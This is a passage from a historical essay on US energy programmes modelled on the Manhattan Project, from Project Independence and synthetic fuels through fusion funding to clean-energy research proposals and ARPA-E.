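In April 1974 the Federal Energy Administration began working out what Nixon's target would require. More than 500 people took part, and their analysis centered on a set of linked computer models called the Project Independence Evaluation System. William Hogan, who ran data and analysis at the agency, explained the method in *Energy Policy Models for Project Independence* (1975).

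A forecaster can't simply estimate production and subtract it from consumption, because both depend on price. Dearer oil leads to more drilling and less driving. It also sends power companies to coal, which raises the price of coal. Hogan's team therefore had to find a set of prices at which every fuel market balanced at once, and they did it by repeated adjustment:

1. They started with trial prices. A demand model of more than 800 equations estimated how much of each fuel each region would buy at those prices.
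2. Specialist teams supplied tables showing how much coal, oil or gas each region could produce at each price, and what labour and materials that would take.
3. A linear programme, which finds the cheapest plan within fixed limits, worked out how to produce, refine and ship enough fuel to meet the trial demand without exceeding the capacity of any pipeline or refinery.
4. The solution also gave the cost of supplying one more unit of each fuel. If that cost differed from the trial price, the computer changed the price, recalculated demand and solved the supply problem again.

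Suppose the trial price of heating oil is $8 a barrel and households want 100 barrels, but the hundredth costs $12 to supply. The next trial price might be $10. Households now want 95 barrels, and the ninety-fifth costs $11. The price is still too low, so it rises again and settles at about $10.70, with households buying 93 barrels. No buyer would then pay more than that for another barrel, and no supplier would provide one for less.

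The agency ran the system for 1977, 1980 and 1985, with imported oil at $4, $7, $11 and $15 a barrel. It tested each price with and without new conservation measures, and with and without new measures to speed up production. It published the results in its Project Independence Report in November 1974. With no new policies and oil at $11, roughly the price at the time, the system projected imports of about 3 million barrels a day in 1985. At $7, it projected about 12 million. The oil price, which Washington did not control, therefore mattered at least as much as any policy the agency tested. If oil stayed expensive, conservation and faster production together might bring imports close to zero by 1985, but cheap oil would put self-sufficiency out of reach.

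Nothing in the report's results supported the target of energy independence by 1980. According to *Project Independence*, an article written soon afterwards in Resources, the report "unabashedly discarded" the premise that independence by that year was necessary or desirable. Officials could say so openly only after Ford replaced Nixon, and the target date became 1985.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), considered the system a valuable innovation with serious problems. GAO's *Review Of The 1974 Project Independence Evaluation System* questioned its estimates of oil and gas supply and of how demand responds to price. The specialist teams had estimated how much the country could produce, which could differ from how much companies would choose to produce. GAO could not test the system independently, partly because the agency had documented so little of it. The "business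 as usual" scenario also assumed that the government would phase out oil price controls in 1975, but Congress decided that year to keep them.

The forecast for $11 oil nevertheless turned out fairly well. In 1985 oil cost about that much after adjusting for inflation, and net imports were a little over 4 million barrels a day. In between, however, the price rose higher than in any of the scenarios. Government analysts kept developing the system, and a descendant of it became a major part of the Energy Department's mid-range forecasting, according to the department's statistical office (EIA, 1979).

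### Two sets of powers Congress refused

Ford's advisers expected energy independence to require about $600 billion of investment over ten years, nearly half of it in electric utilities. Investors were unlikely to fund untried technologies, so Vice President Nelson Rockefeller proposed that the government take the risk. In an October *Letter to the Speaker of the House*, Ford (1975) asked Congress to create an Energy Independence Authority that could invest up to $100 billion over seven years and would close after ten.

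According to a summary of the plan at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the Authority would have a board of five appointed by the president and could borrow $75 billion through the Treasury. It could make loans, guarantee loans or prices, or buy plants and lease them back. *Time* compared it to the Moon programme in size, scope and controversy, though in cash terms it was about five times as large as Apollo.

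Simon, by then treasury secretary, and Ford's chief economist, Alan Greenspan, had argued against the idea inside the administration. Rockefeller made the case for the bill during four days of Senate hearings in April 1976 (Office of the Vice President, *Statement of the Vice President*, 1976), but Congress never passed it. The plan would have freed an energy programme from much of the annual struggle for appropriations, as Roosevelt's discretionary funds had done for Groves, but few legislators wanted to hand over $100 billion in peacetime.

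Carter asked for authority over other agencies' decisions. The Iranian revolution had set off a second oil crisis, and in July 1979 he announced a plan to cut imports by 4.5 million barrels a day by 1990. It included an Energy Mobilization Board to speed up important projects, which he compared to the War Production Board of the Second World War. Energy lawyers set out the final version of the bill in the *Report of the Committee on Legislation* (1980). A company would ask the Board to give its pipeline, refinery or power station priority, and nuclear plants were not eligible. The Board would then have several powers:

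- It would set a deadline for every permit, allowing no agency more than a year and aiming to finish the whole process within two.
- If a federal, state or local agency missed its deadline, the Board could take it to court or make the decision itself.
- It could suspend most laws and regulations that came into force after the company had applied or started building. The exceptions included civil rights, labour conditions, the main air quality standards and water rights.
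- It could recommend waiving an older federal law, but only the president and both houses of Congress together could approve the waiver.

The chairman would exercise most of these powers alone and would serve at the president's pleasure. This was close to Groves's 1958 recommendation to give one man the authority to get things done. But Groves had mostly given orders within his own project, while the Board's chairman would give them to state governments and independent officials with their own laws to apply. One Senate opponent, quoted in the Congressional Record, warned of "an arbitrary government of men rather than a government of laws". Carter, in his *Statement on Senate Approval of the Legislation*, replied in effect that the Board would remove unnecessary delays and leave environmental values and local decisions intact.

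Both chambers passed versions of the bill in 1979, but the final text failed. Environmental groups objected that the Board could override health, safety and environmental laws (League of Conservation Voters, *Energy Mobilization Board*, 1980), and many Republicans disliked its power over the states. On 27 June 1980 the House voted 232 to 131 to send the bill back to negotiators (Voteview, 1980), who never agreed on another version.

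The League somewhat overstated the danger, since the Board could suspend only newer laws on its own. The energy lawyers thought its powers "more apparent than real" and expected them to be useful mainly as a threat. Each suspension required consultations, public hearings and written findings that a court could review. By the time the negotiators had answered the main objections, the Board was slower and weaker than the one Carter had described, but the proposal still alarmed enough people to be defeated.

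Three days after that vote, Carter signed a law that provided billions of dollars for synthetic fuel.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Synthetic fuels, or synfuels, are oil and gas made from other materials, chiefly coal and oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. The United States had enormous deposits of both. The Energy Security Act of 1980 created a Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help private companies build the plants. According to *A Billion Here A Billion There* (1980), the act also set national production goals of at least 500,000 barrels of synthetic oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992.

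The energy economist Hans Landsberg described the scale of those goals in *The Death of Synfuels*, a post-mortem in the magazine *Resources*. A plant making 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, employ perhaps 4,000 people and use about 7 million tons of coal a year. Nobody in the United States had built one. The 1987 goal required building ten such plants in seven years, at $35 billion to $45 billion, and the 1992 goal required forty, at $140 billion or more. Congress planned to give the Corporation $88 billion, with just under $20 billion available immediately.

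The Corporation was meant to attract private money by taking on part of the risk. Under a loan guarantee, the government repaid the lenders if a project failed. Under a price guarantee, the government paid the company the difference if its fuel sold for less than an agreed price. Union Oil's shale plant at Parachute Creek, Colorado, had a guaranteed price of $45 a barrel in January 1987, when crude sold for about $18. The government therefore owed about $27 on each barrel, but nothing when the plant was idle.

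Synfuel projects made economic sense only if oil prices kept rising. Prices began to soften in 1982, and companies pulled out. That May, Exxon abandoned its Colony shale project, putting about 2,000 people out of work. In GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*, industry officials said they had dropped projects mainly because of the oil glut, uncertainty about prices and the huge cost of construction. They also blamed a 1982 tax law that reduced their returns.

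Resources' *Synfuels* reported that only two major plants were under construction at the start of 1983, and both had received federal help before the Corporation existed. In February, the Congressional Research Service (1983) said that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. That was 6% to 12% of the legal goal.

| Plant | Product | Federal support | What happened |
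|---|---|---|---|
| Great Plains, North Dakota | Gas from coal, equal to 22,000 barrels of oil a day | Guarantee on $1.54 billion of loans, from the Energy Department | Worked, but its owners defaulted in 1985 and the government took it over |
| Parachute Creek, Colorado | Up to 10,400 barrels a day of oil from shale | Up to $900 million in price and loan guarantees | Reached about 4,500 barrels a day at times by early 1987; closed in 1991 |
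| Cool Water, California | Gas from coal, burned for electricity | $120 million price guarantee | Started in 1984 and ran well |
| Dow, Louisiana | Gas from coal | $620 million price guarantee | Started in 1987 and ran until the mid-1990s |

The Corporation backed the last three and a much smaller heavy oil project in Texas. Even with Great Plains, the plants could have produced less than a tenth of the 1987 goal. At full capacity, Parachute Creek would have replaced about 0.2% of the country's 1986 net oil imports.

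Some of the problems were technical. Union finished its plant in 1983 but could not cool and remove the spent shale properly, and by the end of 1986 it had spent $961 million on a project budgeted at $472 million. GAO's *Alternative Fuels* (1987) found that the plant ran for no more than a week between unplanned shutdowns. Great Plains made gas reliably, but at a price buyers did not want to pay. GAO's *Status of the Great Plains Coal Gasification Project* describes how the owners withdrew when the Energy Department refused in July 1985 to restructure its aid. A rural electricity cooperative later bought the plant and kept it running.

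The Corporation also overestimated future oil prices. In October 1985 it assumed that crude would cost $69 a barrel in 1996, while two private forecasters expected $40 and $47. The actual price was a little over $20. The Corporation used its forecast to justify another $500 million for Union, while Congress was already debating whether to close the Corporation down.

The Corporation was also badly run. Landsberg complained that its managers saw themselves as investment bankers, screening applicants for creditworthiness when they should have been managing innovation. Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement* reported that by 1984 the Corporation had financed only two projects and several senior officials had resigned amid accusations of mismanagement. One congressman called it a "fiscal Frankenstein", and the Reagan administration had little interest in defending it.

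Congress had made $16.5 billion available to the Corporation but cut this to $7.9 billion by 1985. That December it cancelled the uncommitted funds, and the Corporation closed on 18 April 1986. It had committed $1.7 billion, about 2% of the $88 billion in the original plan.

Landsberg blamed the production goal itself. He thought the programme should have built a few plants to learn what they cost and how they performed, and he thought abolishing it was unwise because the country might one day need that knowledge. His argument holds even though prices fell, since engineers can learn a great deal from a plant that loses money. But the fall in prices is a strong argument against the original goal. If the Corporation had reached 500,000 barrels a day in 1987 at Union's guaranteed price, the government would have owed producers about $5 billion a year until the guarantees ran out.

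Throughout this period, South Africa made petrol from coal for a government that feared an oil boycott and would pay to guard against one. Making synfuels from coal was therefore possible for a buyer who put security before cost. But the American programme paid companies to produce a fuel that ordinary customers would buy only if it was as cheap as oil.

### Imports and the shale boom

The simplest test of Project Independence is the share of the oil Americans used that was imported. The Energy Department measures this share using net imports, which are imports minus exports of crude oil and refined products.

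| Year | Net imports as a share of oil used |
|---|---|
| 1973 | 35% |
| 1977 | 47% |
| 1980 | 37% |
| 1985 | 27% |
| 2005 | 60% |
| 2025 | Below zero: exports exceeded imports by more than 2 million barrels a day |

When Nixon's deadline passed, the country was slightly more dependent on imported oil than when he had set it. Imports then fell for several years, largely because high prices and a recession cut consumption. More efficient cars and oil from Alaska, where Congress had approved a pipeline in November 1973, also helped. Once oil became cheap again, imports rose for two decades.

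The figures reversed because of a different kind of shale from the one Union was mining. In parts of Texas, North Dakota and Pennsylvania, the shale already holds finished oil or gas but is too dense to let it flow. Companies drill down, turn the well sideways along the layer, and pump in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock. Shale gas output began to rise rapidly in the mid-2000s, and shale oil output followed a few years later. In 2020 the United States was a net exporter of petroleum for the first full year since the 1940s.

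Federal research contributed to this. In 1976 ERDA began a programme on gas shales in the eastern states. The programme mapped the rock, tested ways of fracturing it and later helped pay for an early horizontal shale well in West Virginia. It cost roughly $100 million over about 16 years, a small fraction of the loans behind the Great Plains plant. Government laboratories also worked on better drill bits and ways to track underground cracks by listening for tiny tremors. A tax credit that Congress passed in 1980 for gas that was hard to extract from rock probably mattered as well, because it helped companies keep drilling when gas was cheap.

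The case for crediting private industry is at least as strong. Oil companies had been fracturing wells since the late 1940s and did much to develop horizontal drilling. The Texas company Mitchell Energy started work on the Barnett shale in 1981 and took about 17 years to find a cheap enough method, which was to fracture the rock with a thin mixture of water and sand. It adapted this from another company's wells. Mitchell also drew on federal research and on an industry institute funded by a federally approved surcharge on gas customers. Federal money probably brought the boom forward, perhaps by some years, but nobody can say how many. That money went mainly to gas, and companies later applied the techniques to oil when high prices made it worthwhile.

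Project Independence deserves only a little of the credit. Some of the useful research began under an agency that Nixon had asked for, but it was a minor item with no production target, and it produced results a quarter of a century after his deadline. Net exports also have not given the country all that he wanted. American refineries still import several million barrels of crude a day, partly because many of them are designed for heavier oil than the shale wells produce. The price of oil also still depends on the world market. The United States was a net exporter of petroleum when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, yet by June its drivers were paying a record $5 a gallon for gasoline.

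## Authorising without paying: fusion power

On 7 October 1980, three months after signing the synthetic fuels law, Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, another energy law with a deadline. It set a national goal of running a demonstration fusion power plant around 2000. Hardly anyone in Congress had opposed it. Over the next two decades Congress appropriated well under half of the money the Energy Department had estimated such a plant would require, and nobody built one.

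Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, whereas today's nuclear plants split heavy ones. The easiest fuel is a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, deuterium, which is plentiful in seawater, and tritium, which a reactor would have to make from lithium. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only at about 100 million degrees Celsius, at which point the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A reactor must also pack about 300 trillion particles into each cubic centimetre and hold them for at least a second, according to GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983). The usual method is to trap the plasma in a magnetic field, most often inside a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Another is inertial confinement, in which lasers crush a pellet of fuel so fast that it burns before it flies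 apart.

A working fusion reactor is about as well defined a product as a bomb, since it has to send out more electricity than it takes in. How to build one was far less clear. By the early 1980s, some experiments had reached 80 million degrees and others had come near the required density and confinement time, but no machine had managed all three at once. None had reached breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as the heating puts in. Engineers also didn't know which materials could survive years of bombardment by neutrons from fusion, and they still have little direct evidence.

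### Five budgets, five dates

In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) worked out how much difference money would make to fusion development. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* contains five schedules, called Logics. The planners left the choice of schedule to the White House and Congress.

| Pace | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 until it starts (1978 dollars) |
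|---|---|---|
| I. Level research effort | Perhaps never | – |
| II. Moderate | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going slowly would have saved no money overall, because the government would have had to pay for laboratories and staff over more years. Only the maximum effort would have cost much more, because it meant building many more machines at once.

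The planners treated the aggressive pace as their reference case. They budgeted for three prototype machines of competing designs, an engineering test reactor, two experimental power reactors and a demonstration plant, and expected to drop the weaker designs along the way. This was close to what Groves had done with uranium, except that the planners allowed two decades. They listed 21 areas in which a reactor would need successful tests, 17 in engineering and economics and four in physics. In a pessimistic version of the plan, which assumed disappointing early results, the demonstration plant would start in 2005.

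Annual appropriations had grown tenfold between 1971 and 1977. Adjusted for inflation, they peaked in 1977, according to figures in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a Congressional Research Service report. The next table converts these figures to 1978 dollars, which the planners used.

| Fiscal year | Aggressive plan | Moderate plan | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
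| 1978 | $410 million | $303 million | $325 million |
| 1982 | $755 million | $403 million | $322 million |
| 1985 | $686 million | $415 million | $273 million |
| 1990 | $746 million | $613 million | $173 million |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $600 million | $168 million |
| 1998 | $654 million | $683 million | $99 million |

From 1978 to 1998 Congress appropriated about $4.5 billion in these dollars, or 29% of the cost of the aggressive plan. From 1980 on, its appropriations were below even those in the moderate plan. The planners had warned that under a level research effort "a practical fusion power system might never be built".

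### McCormack's law

In January 1980, Mike McCormack, a Washington state Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on energy research, asked Carter to make a fusion demonstration plant a national goal. Before entering politics, McCormack had been a research scientist at Hanford, the Manhattan Project's plutonium site. Robert Hirsch, who had started ERDA's planning and now worked for Exxon, chaired a panel that advised the subcommittee's parent committee. According to *Prospects for practical fusion power*, the panel concluded that fusion could be commercial before 2000 "if a national commitment is made soon".

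McCormack's first bill required an engineering test reactor by 1987. The Energy Department opposed it as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). A second panel, under Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories, then concluded that the country was ready to build a more modest machine and recommended doubling the budget over five to seven years. In August the House passed McCormack's bill by 365 to 7. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hydrogen fusion* described it as authorising $20 billion over two decades. The final law was a compromise between McCormack's bill and a similar Senate bill from Paul Tsongas, a Massachusetts Democrat.

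People usually cited Apollo as the precedent. The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientists see 'takeoff' for fusion power in 10 years* (1980) reported that some of the department's critics wanted an equally intensive fusion effort. John Clarke, a senior official in the fusion office, thought that would be wasteful for the moment. He said that by 1990 researchers would "know where the moon is and how to get there", and an Apollo-style programme could begin. In 1982 John Marcum, a Reagan White House official, also compared fusion with past projects, but to argue for going slowly. He considered it harder than either the Moon landing or the Manhattan Project, and too expensive for the United States to pursue alone.

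The US Congress's *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* declared that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". It called for an engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century, though the plant did not have to produce electricity at a competitive price. The Act found that this would require increasing funding by 25% in each of fiscal 1982 and 1983 and doubling it within seven years, before inflation.

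But those increases appear only in the law's findings, which did not oblige anyone to fund them. The clause authorising money covers only fiscal 1981 and leaves the amount to the department's ordinary authorisation act. The $20 billion appears nowhere in the text. Congress had therefore neither appropriated nor really authorised money for a 20-year programme.

In *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, Carter (1980) praised McCormack's foresight and wrote of "considerable confidence" in controlled fusion. A month later, Carter and McCormack both lost their elections, and the Republicans took the Senate.

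### From an energy programme to a science programme

The Reagan administration treated fusion better than most energy research. In his first budget, Reagan requested $460 million for fusion, more than Carter had requested the year before, while cutting the request for renewable energy by almost two-thirds. Congress appropriated $451 million for fusion in fiscal 1982, or 92% of the amount envisaged in the act, and $466 million in 1983, or 76%.

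This was enough to end the plan. GAO found that by April 1983 the Energy Department had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant. It now intended to build one machine of intermediate size and leave the demonstration plant to industry. But industry representatives told the auditors that companies would not commit large sums until somebody had built a prototype that proved fusion could pay, and companies were waiting for the government to build it.

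Congress cut deeper the following year. The House Appropriations Committee complained that fusion was "somewhat earlier in its development cycle than was predicted" a decade before, and that the energy secretary had put commercial power 40 to 50 years away. Physics Today's *Congress cuts magnetic fusion budget, so DOE orders cutbacks* (1984) reported that legislators cut $43 million from a request of $483 million. Another House committee had voted to increase the programme's authorisation by $9 million, but authorising committees don't have to find the money for what they approve.

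Oil was getting cheaper, too. The US Department of Energy (1985) acknowledged that there was less urgency than when it had planned for a reactor by 2000. A decade later, in its budget request for fiscal 1996, the department was aiming for a demonstration plant by about 2025 and a commercial one by about 2040. Congress responded by cutting the annual appropriation from $373 million to $244 million. The department's *Strategic Plan for the Restructured U.S. Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996) then shifted the programme's focus from energy development to research on plasma and fusion science. On orders from Congress, the department closed its largest tokamak in 1997 and left ITER, an international project to design a much bigger one, in 1998.

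In 1979 the department had told a House committee that a demonstration plant by 2000 would cost $11.9 billion from 1981 onwards, in 1981 dollars. Congress appropriated about $5 billion over those 20 years, in the same dollars.

### Was it only the money?

Many fusion scientists believe that the United States could have had a reactor if it had paid for one. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, points out that the country built no major new machine on the path to a power plant after the tokamak it began in the 1970s. He thought the Compact Ignition Tokamak, a smaller machine that the department cancelled around 1990, would probably have ignited a plasma by the time he was writing. Dean chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan, so he was defending his own forecast. But Rowberg, who had no such stake, also thought that with full funding the program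 might have proved the science and possibly even produced a demonstration plant on schedule.

The best evidence against them is the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which Congress did fund. It cost $314 million, and the department expected it to reach breakeven in 1986. The 1984 budget cut delayed its experiments with tritium, which began in December 1993. It produced at most about 10.7 million watts of fusion power, roughly a quarter of the power heating the plasma. Lack of money explains much of the delay but is a poor explanation for a result so far below breakeven. In the early 1980s physicists had found that tokamak plasmas leak heat faster the harder they are heated, and they learned only gradually how to limit the problem. By the late 1990s Europe and Japan were both spending considerably more than the United States, yet the best result anywhere in a tokamak burning deuterium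 and tritium was about 0.6 of breakeven. A commercial reactor would need more than ten times breakeven.

Engineers in the 1980s lacked the materials for a fusion reactor partly because the government had stopped paying to look for them. The department had begun building a facility in Washington state to test metals under intense neutron bombardment, then halted it to save money. The head of the department's research office told GAO that the facility could have gathered the necessary data in three to five years. The department's existing, smaller neutron source would need between 500 and 2,000 years.

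Parallel approaches also suffered. The tokamak's main rival was the magnetic mirror, a long tube with strong magnets at each end that reflect the plasma back. By 1982 it was at least three years behind, largely because it lacked money. The department completed a $372 million mirror machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California in 1986, then mothballed it without running any experiments.

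The cuts probably delayed the United States by a decade or more in finding out whether a tokamak could ignite. Full funding is much less likely to have put a plant on the grid by 2000, since the 1976 schedule depended on a series of machines that each had to work reasonably well before the next could start. Congress's finding in 1980 that money was the only obstacle was premature, because fusion researchers did not yet understand what a reactor had to do. Groves could start building factories before his scientists had finished their work because they already understood what the factories had to do.

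### Ignition on a weapons budget

When Congress created the Energy Department in the late 1970s, it moved laser fusion research into the separate account for nuclear weapons. Lasers that crush fuel pellets can reproduce, on a tiny scale, some of the conditions inside an exploding hydrogen bomb. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, its weapons laboratories needed such experiments to check the computer models they use to judge whether ageing warheads still work.

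This was the case for the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which aims 192 laser beams at a peppercorn-sized target. It opened in 2009, years late, at a cost of about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the original estimate. It then missed its 2012 deadline for ignition. That record would have endangered the magnetic programme, but the weapons laboratories wanted data from the shots whether or not the fuel ignited, and Congress kept paying. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave inertial fusion research about $690 million within the weapons budget.

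On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15 megajoules, the first time a controlled fusion experiment had released more energy than the target received. In April 2025 the facility produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of more than four.

These results settled a scientific question that had been open since the 1960s, but the facility is far from being a power plant. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the 2025 result produced less than 3% as much energy as the lasers used. The facility also fires about once a day on average, while designs for laser power plants typically require several shots a second.

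### Roadmaps and private money

By 2013 fusion was on Wellerstein's list of goals for which people kept demanding a new Manhattan Project. In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, Congress authorised just over $1 billion a year for fusion research, but it appropriated $763 million for fiscal 2023 and $790 million for 2024. Both amounts were about a quarter below the authorised level, almost the same shortfall as in 1983. The Trump administration requested $745 million for fiscal 2026.

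In October 2025 a commission whose chairs included senators from both parties called for a one-time federal investment of $10 billion in fusion. The Energy Department released a fusion roadmap the same month, with milestones running to the mid-2030s, but did not commit to any level of funding in it. The roadmap lists six areas where engineers still lack answers, including structural materials, the problem that the cancelled test facility was supposed to solve four decades earlier. Soon after releasing the roadmap, the department set up a separate Office of Fusion. It has also made fusion one of the challenges in the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science.

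Unlike in 1980, private investors are now paying for much of the work. By July 2025 fusion companies worldwide had raised nearly $10 billion. They raised $2.6 billion of that in the previous twelve months, more than three times the federal government's annual budget for fusion energy research. The witnesses at the House hearing *Igniting America's Energy Future* (2025) that September included the heads of two fusion companies, Pacific Fusion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Commonwealth, which grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had by then raised almost $3 billion. It was building a tokamak near Boston, planned to start it in 2027, and expected it to pass breakeven.

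The totals make the industry look somewhat stronger than it is, because a few companies hold most of the money and many investors are funding designs that have never come near breakeven. Public money still matters, because Commonwealth's tokamak draws on decades of federally funded research and few investors will pay for a neutron source that every competitor can use.

Fusion companies have also begun to find customers for their electricity. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a plant that Helion, a company in Washington state, aimed to open in 2028. In 2025 Google agreed to buy half the output of the first power plant Commonwealth plans to build, in Virginia in the early 2030s. Both buyers want large amounts of steady, carbon-free power for their data centres, and may pay extra to get it. But the plants do not yet exist, and the developers still have to raise the money to build them.

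## Funding research without a government buyer: clean energy and climate

Solar panels, wind turbines and rechargeable batteries, unlike fusion reactors, already worked and were on sale in the early 2000s, but for most uses they cost much more than burning coal, oil or gas. Those fuels supplied about 85% of the world's energy and released most of the carbon dioxide that is warming the planet. Scientists and politicians who wanted a Manhattan Project for clean energy hoped that a burst of publicly funded research would make the alternatives cheap enough to replace fossil fuels.

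### Four calls, 2002 to 2019

In November 2002 the physicist Martin Hoffert of New York University, with Caldeira, Benford and 15 others, published a survey of carbon-free energy in *Science*. They estimated that by mid-century the world might need several times as much carbon-free power as it was then getting from fossil fuels. They found "severe deficiencies" in every option they examined and asked for intensive research on a broad range of them. In a *New York Times* article the following year, Hoffert called for "maybe six or seven" programmes the size of the Manhattan Project or Apollo running at once, and several hundred billion dollars over 10 to 15 years.

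Two Princeton researchers, Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow, countered in 2004 that the world could keep its emissions from rising for 50 years by greatly expanding its use of technologies that companies had already adopted somewhere. If they were right, clean energy needed customers more than new inventions.

In 2008 Senator Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican, gave a speech at Oak Ridge proposing a five-year project to put the country on a path to "clean energy independence" within a generation. He was worried about petrol at $4 a gallon as well as the climate. The speech became an article that summer in Issues in Science and Technology, *A New Manhattan Project for Clean Energy Independence*, which listed seven challenges: plug-in cars, carbon capture for coal plants, cheaper solar power, nuclear waste, biofuels, efficient buildings and fusion. Alexander wanted to pursue several tracks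 at once under the kind of "centralized, gruff leadership" that Groves had provided, but he named no leader, agency or budget. He acknowledged that engineers already knew how to do much of the work on buildings, and that most of the challenge was to speed it up "in a decentralized society", a task for which Groves's methods offer little help.

Randy Forbes, a Virginia Republican, attached a sum to the idea. He presented his bill, H.R. 6260, the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, to the House that June. As the Congressional Record (2008) shows, he wanted the country to be 50% energy independent in 10 years and 100% in 20. He asked for $24 billion, roughly what the original project would have cost in 2008 dollars. Grants would take $10 billion, and the rest would go on prizes. A later version, the U.S. Congress' *New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence* (2011), listed seven:

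| Goal | Prize |
|---|---|
| A car with a 750-mile range (70 miles a gallon if it burns petrol), at most 10% dearer than a comparable model | $500 million |
| A building that uses half the usual energy and costs at most 15% more | $250 million |
| A 300-megawatt solar plant at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour or less | $250 million |
| A biofuel at most 5% dearer than petrol | $1 billion |
| Carbon capture that raises a coal plant's operating costs by at most 15% | $1 billion |
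| A process that makes nuclear waste harmless | $1 billion |
| A fusion plant of more than 300 megawatts | $10 billion |

Prizes appeal to legislators because the government pays only for success. Forbes also barred the energy secretary from announcing a prize until Congress had appropriated the money for it, a safeguard that the fusion law of 1980 lacked. His grants could cover at most 15% of a project's cost, so researchers would have had to raise almost $57 billion elsewhere to use up the $10 billion in grants.

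H.R. 6260 never got past a subcommittee. In 2009 the House considered a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. In *A New Manhattan Project*, Forbes (2011) recalled offering his plan as the alternative that relied on "innovation, rather than taxation". The House rejected his plan by 256 to 172 and narrowly passed the cap-and-trade bill, which never reached a vote in the Senate. The 2011 version of his plan never left committee.

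By 2019 Alexander chaired the Senate subcommittee that drafts the Energy Department's appropriation. That March he revived his proposal with ten challenges, as he told the subcommittee in *Chairman Lamar Alexander Opening Statement* (Alexander, 2019). He added advanced nuclear reactors, natural gas and supercomputing to the list and called for doubling federal energy research, according to ASME's *Senator Lamar Alexander Releases Manhattan Project for Clean Energy Proposal*. He was responding to the Green New Deal, a much broader Democratic plan for public investment. Roll Call's *Republican proposes Green 'Manhattan Project' in lieu of Green New Deal* reported at the time that no bill accompanied the proposal.

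### A product with millions of buyers

The government was the only buyer of the atomic bomb and hardly cared about its price, whereas clean energy needs millions of buyers who do care about price. *A "Manhattan Project" for climate change?* (Yang and Oppenheimer, 2007) and *Technology policy and global warming* (Mowery, Nelson and Martin) both base their case against the "Manhattan Project" slogan on this difference.

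Economists give two reasons why markets produce too little clean technology. Companies do too little research because others copy their discoveries, leaving them with only part of the value. People who burn fossil fuels also don't pay for the damage, so the price of those fuels is too low. Public research funding addresses the first problem but doesn't make fossil fuel users pay for the damage.

Suppose a utility can make electricity from coal at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, and each kilowatt-hour does 4 cents' worth of damage to other people. Government laboratories then bring the cost of a clean source down from 15 cents to 8. Society would be better off with the clean source, since coal costs 10 cents when the damage is counted, but the utility still pays only 6 and has no reason to switch. A tax of 4 cents a kilowatt-hour on coal power would give it one by raising its cost to 10 cents. If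 research had brought the clean source down only to 12 cents, even the full tax would not be enough, and the government would have to subsidise the first buyers.

Mowery and his colleagues think new energy technologies usually start in that last position. Early versions of almost anything are expensive and unreliable, as the computers of the 1950s were, and they improve as people use them, so a programme that ends when the prototype works ends too early. Yang and Oppenheimer put more weight on choosing the right policy. They wanted an emissions limit that let companies decide how to meet it, because American governments had a poor record of picking energy technologies for commercial markets. Their main example of this was synthetic fuels.

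Mowery and colleagues also preferred different precedents, such as American farm research. It had money from both federal and state governments, research stations spread across the country's soils and climates, and farmers who wanted the results. British farm research had weaker links with universities and industry, and achieved less. Mowery and colleagues were also wary of prizes, since a fair contest needs a precise target that judges can check. Forbes's carbon capture prize would not have met this requirement, because the winner's storage site had to have an estimated chance of leaking of no more than 1% over 5,000 years.

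Advocates of a research push reasonably reply that the government had neglected even the part of the problem that research can solve. The Energy Department's research spending fell from more than $10 billion around 1980 to less than $4 billion in the late 1990s, in 1992 dollars. A tax on coal can't make a utility buy technology that hasn't been invented. The critics largely agreed. Yang and Oppenheimer wanted research "pursued on an expanded scale", but alongside limits on emissions. *America's Energy Innovation Problem and How to Fix It*, a paper from MIT, also favoured more early-stage research. But it argued that existing institutions could not solve the problem by doing more of the same, and that the hardest part came later, between the laboratory and the market.

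The two sides differed mainly over whether research could come before regulation or replace it. Yang and Oppenheimer feared that politicians would use a Manhattan Project as a substitute for regulation, and Forbes did so two years later. But Congress never passed a national limit on emissions, and research was sometimes the only climate policy that enough legislators in both parties would support.

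### ARPA-E, the hubs and Mission Innovation

Congress authorised the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) in August 2007, on the recommendation of a panel of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The panel had suggested $300 million for the first year, rising to $1 billion a year within about six years. Congress authorised the $300 million but did not appropriate any money. The agency got its first substantial funding in 2009, when the economic stimulus law gave it $400 million.

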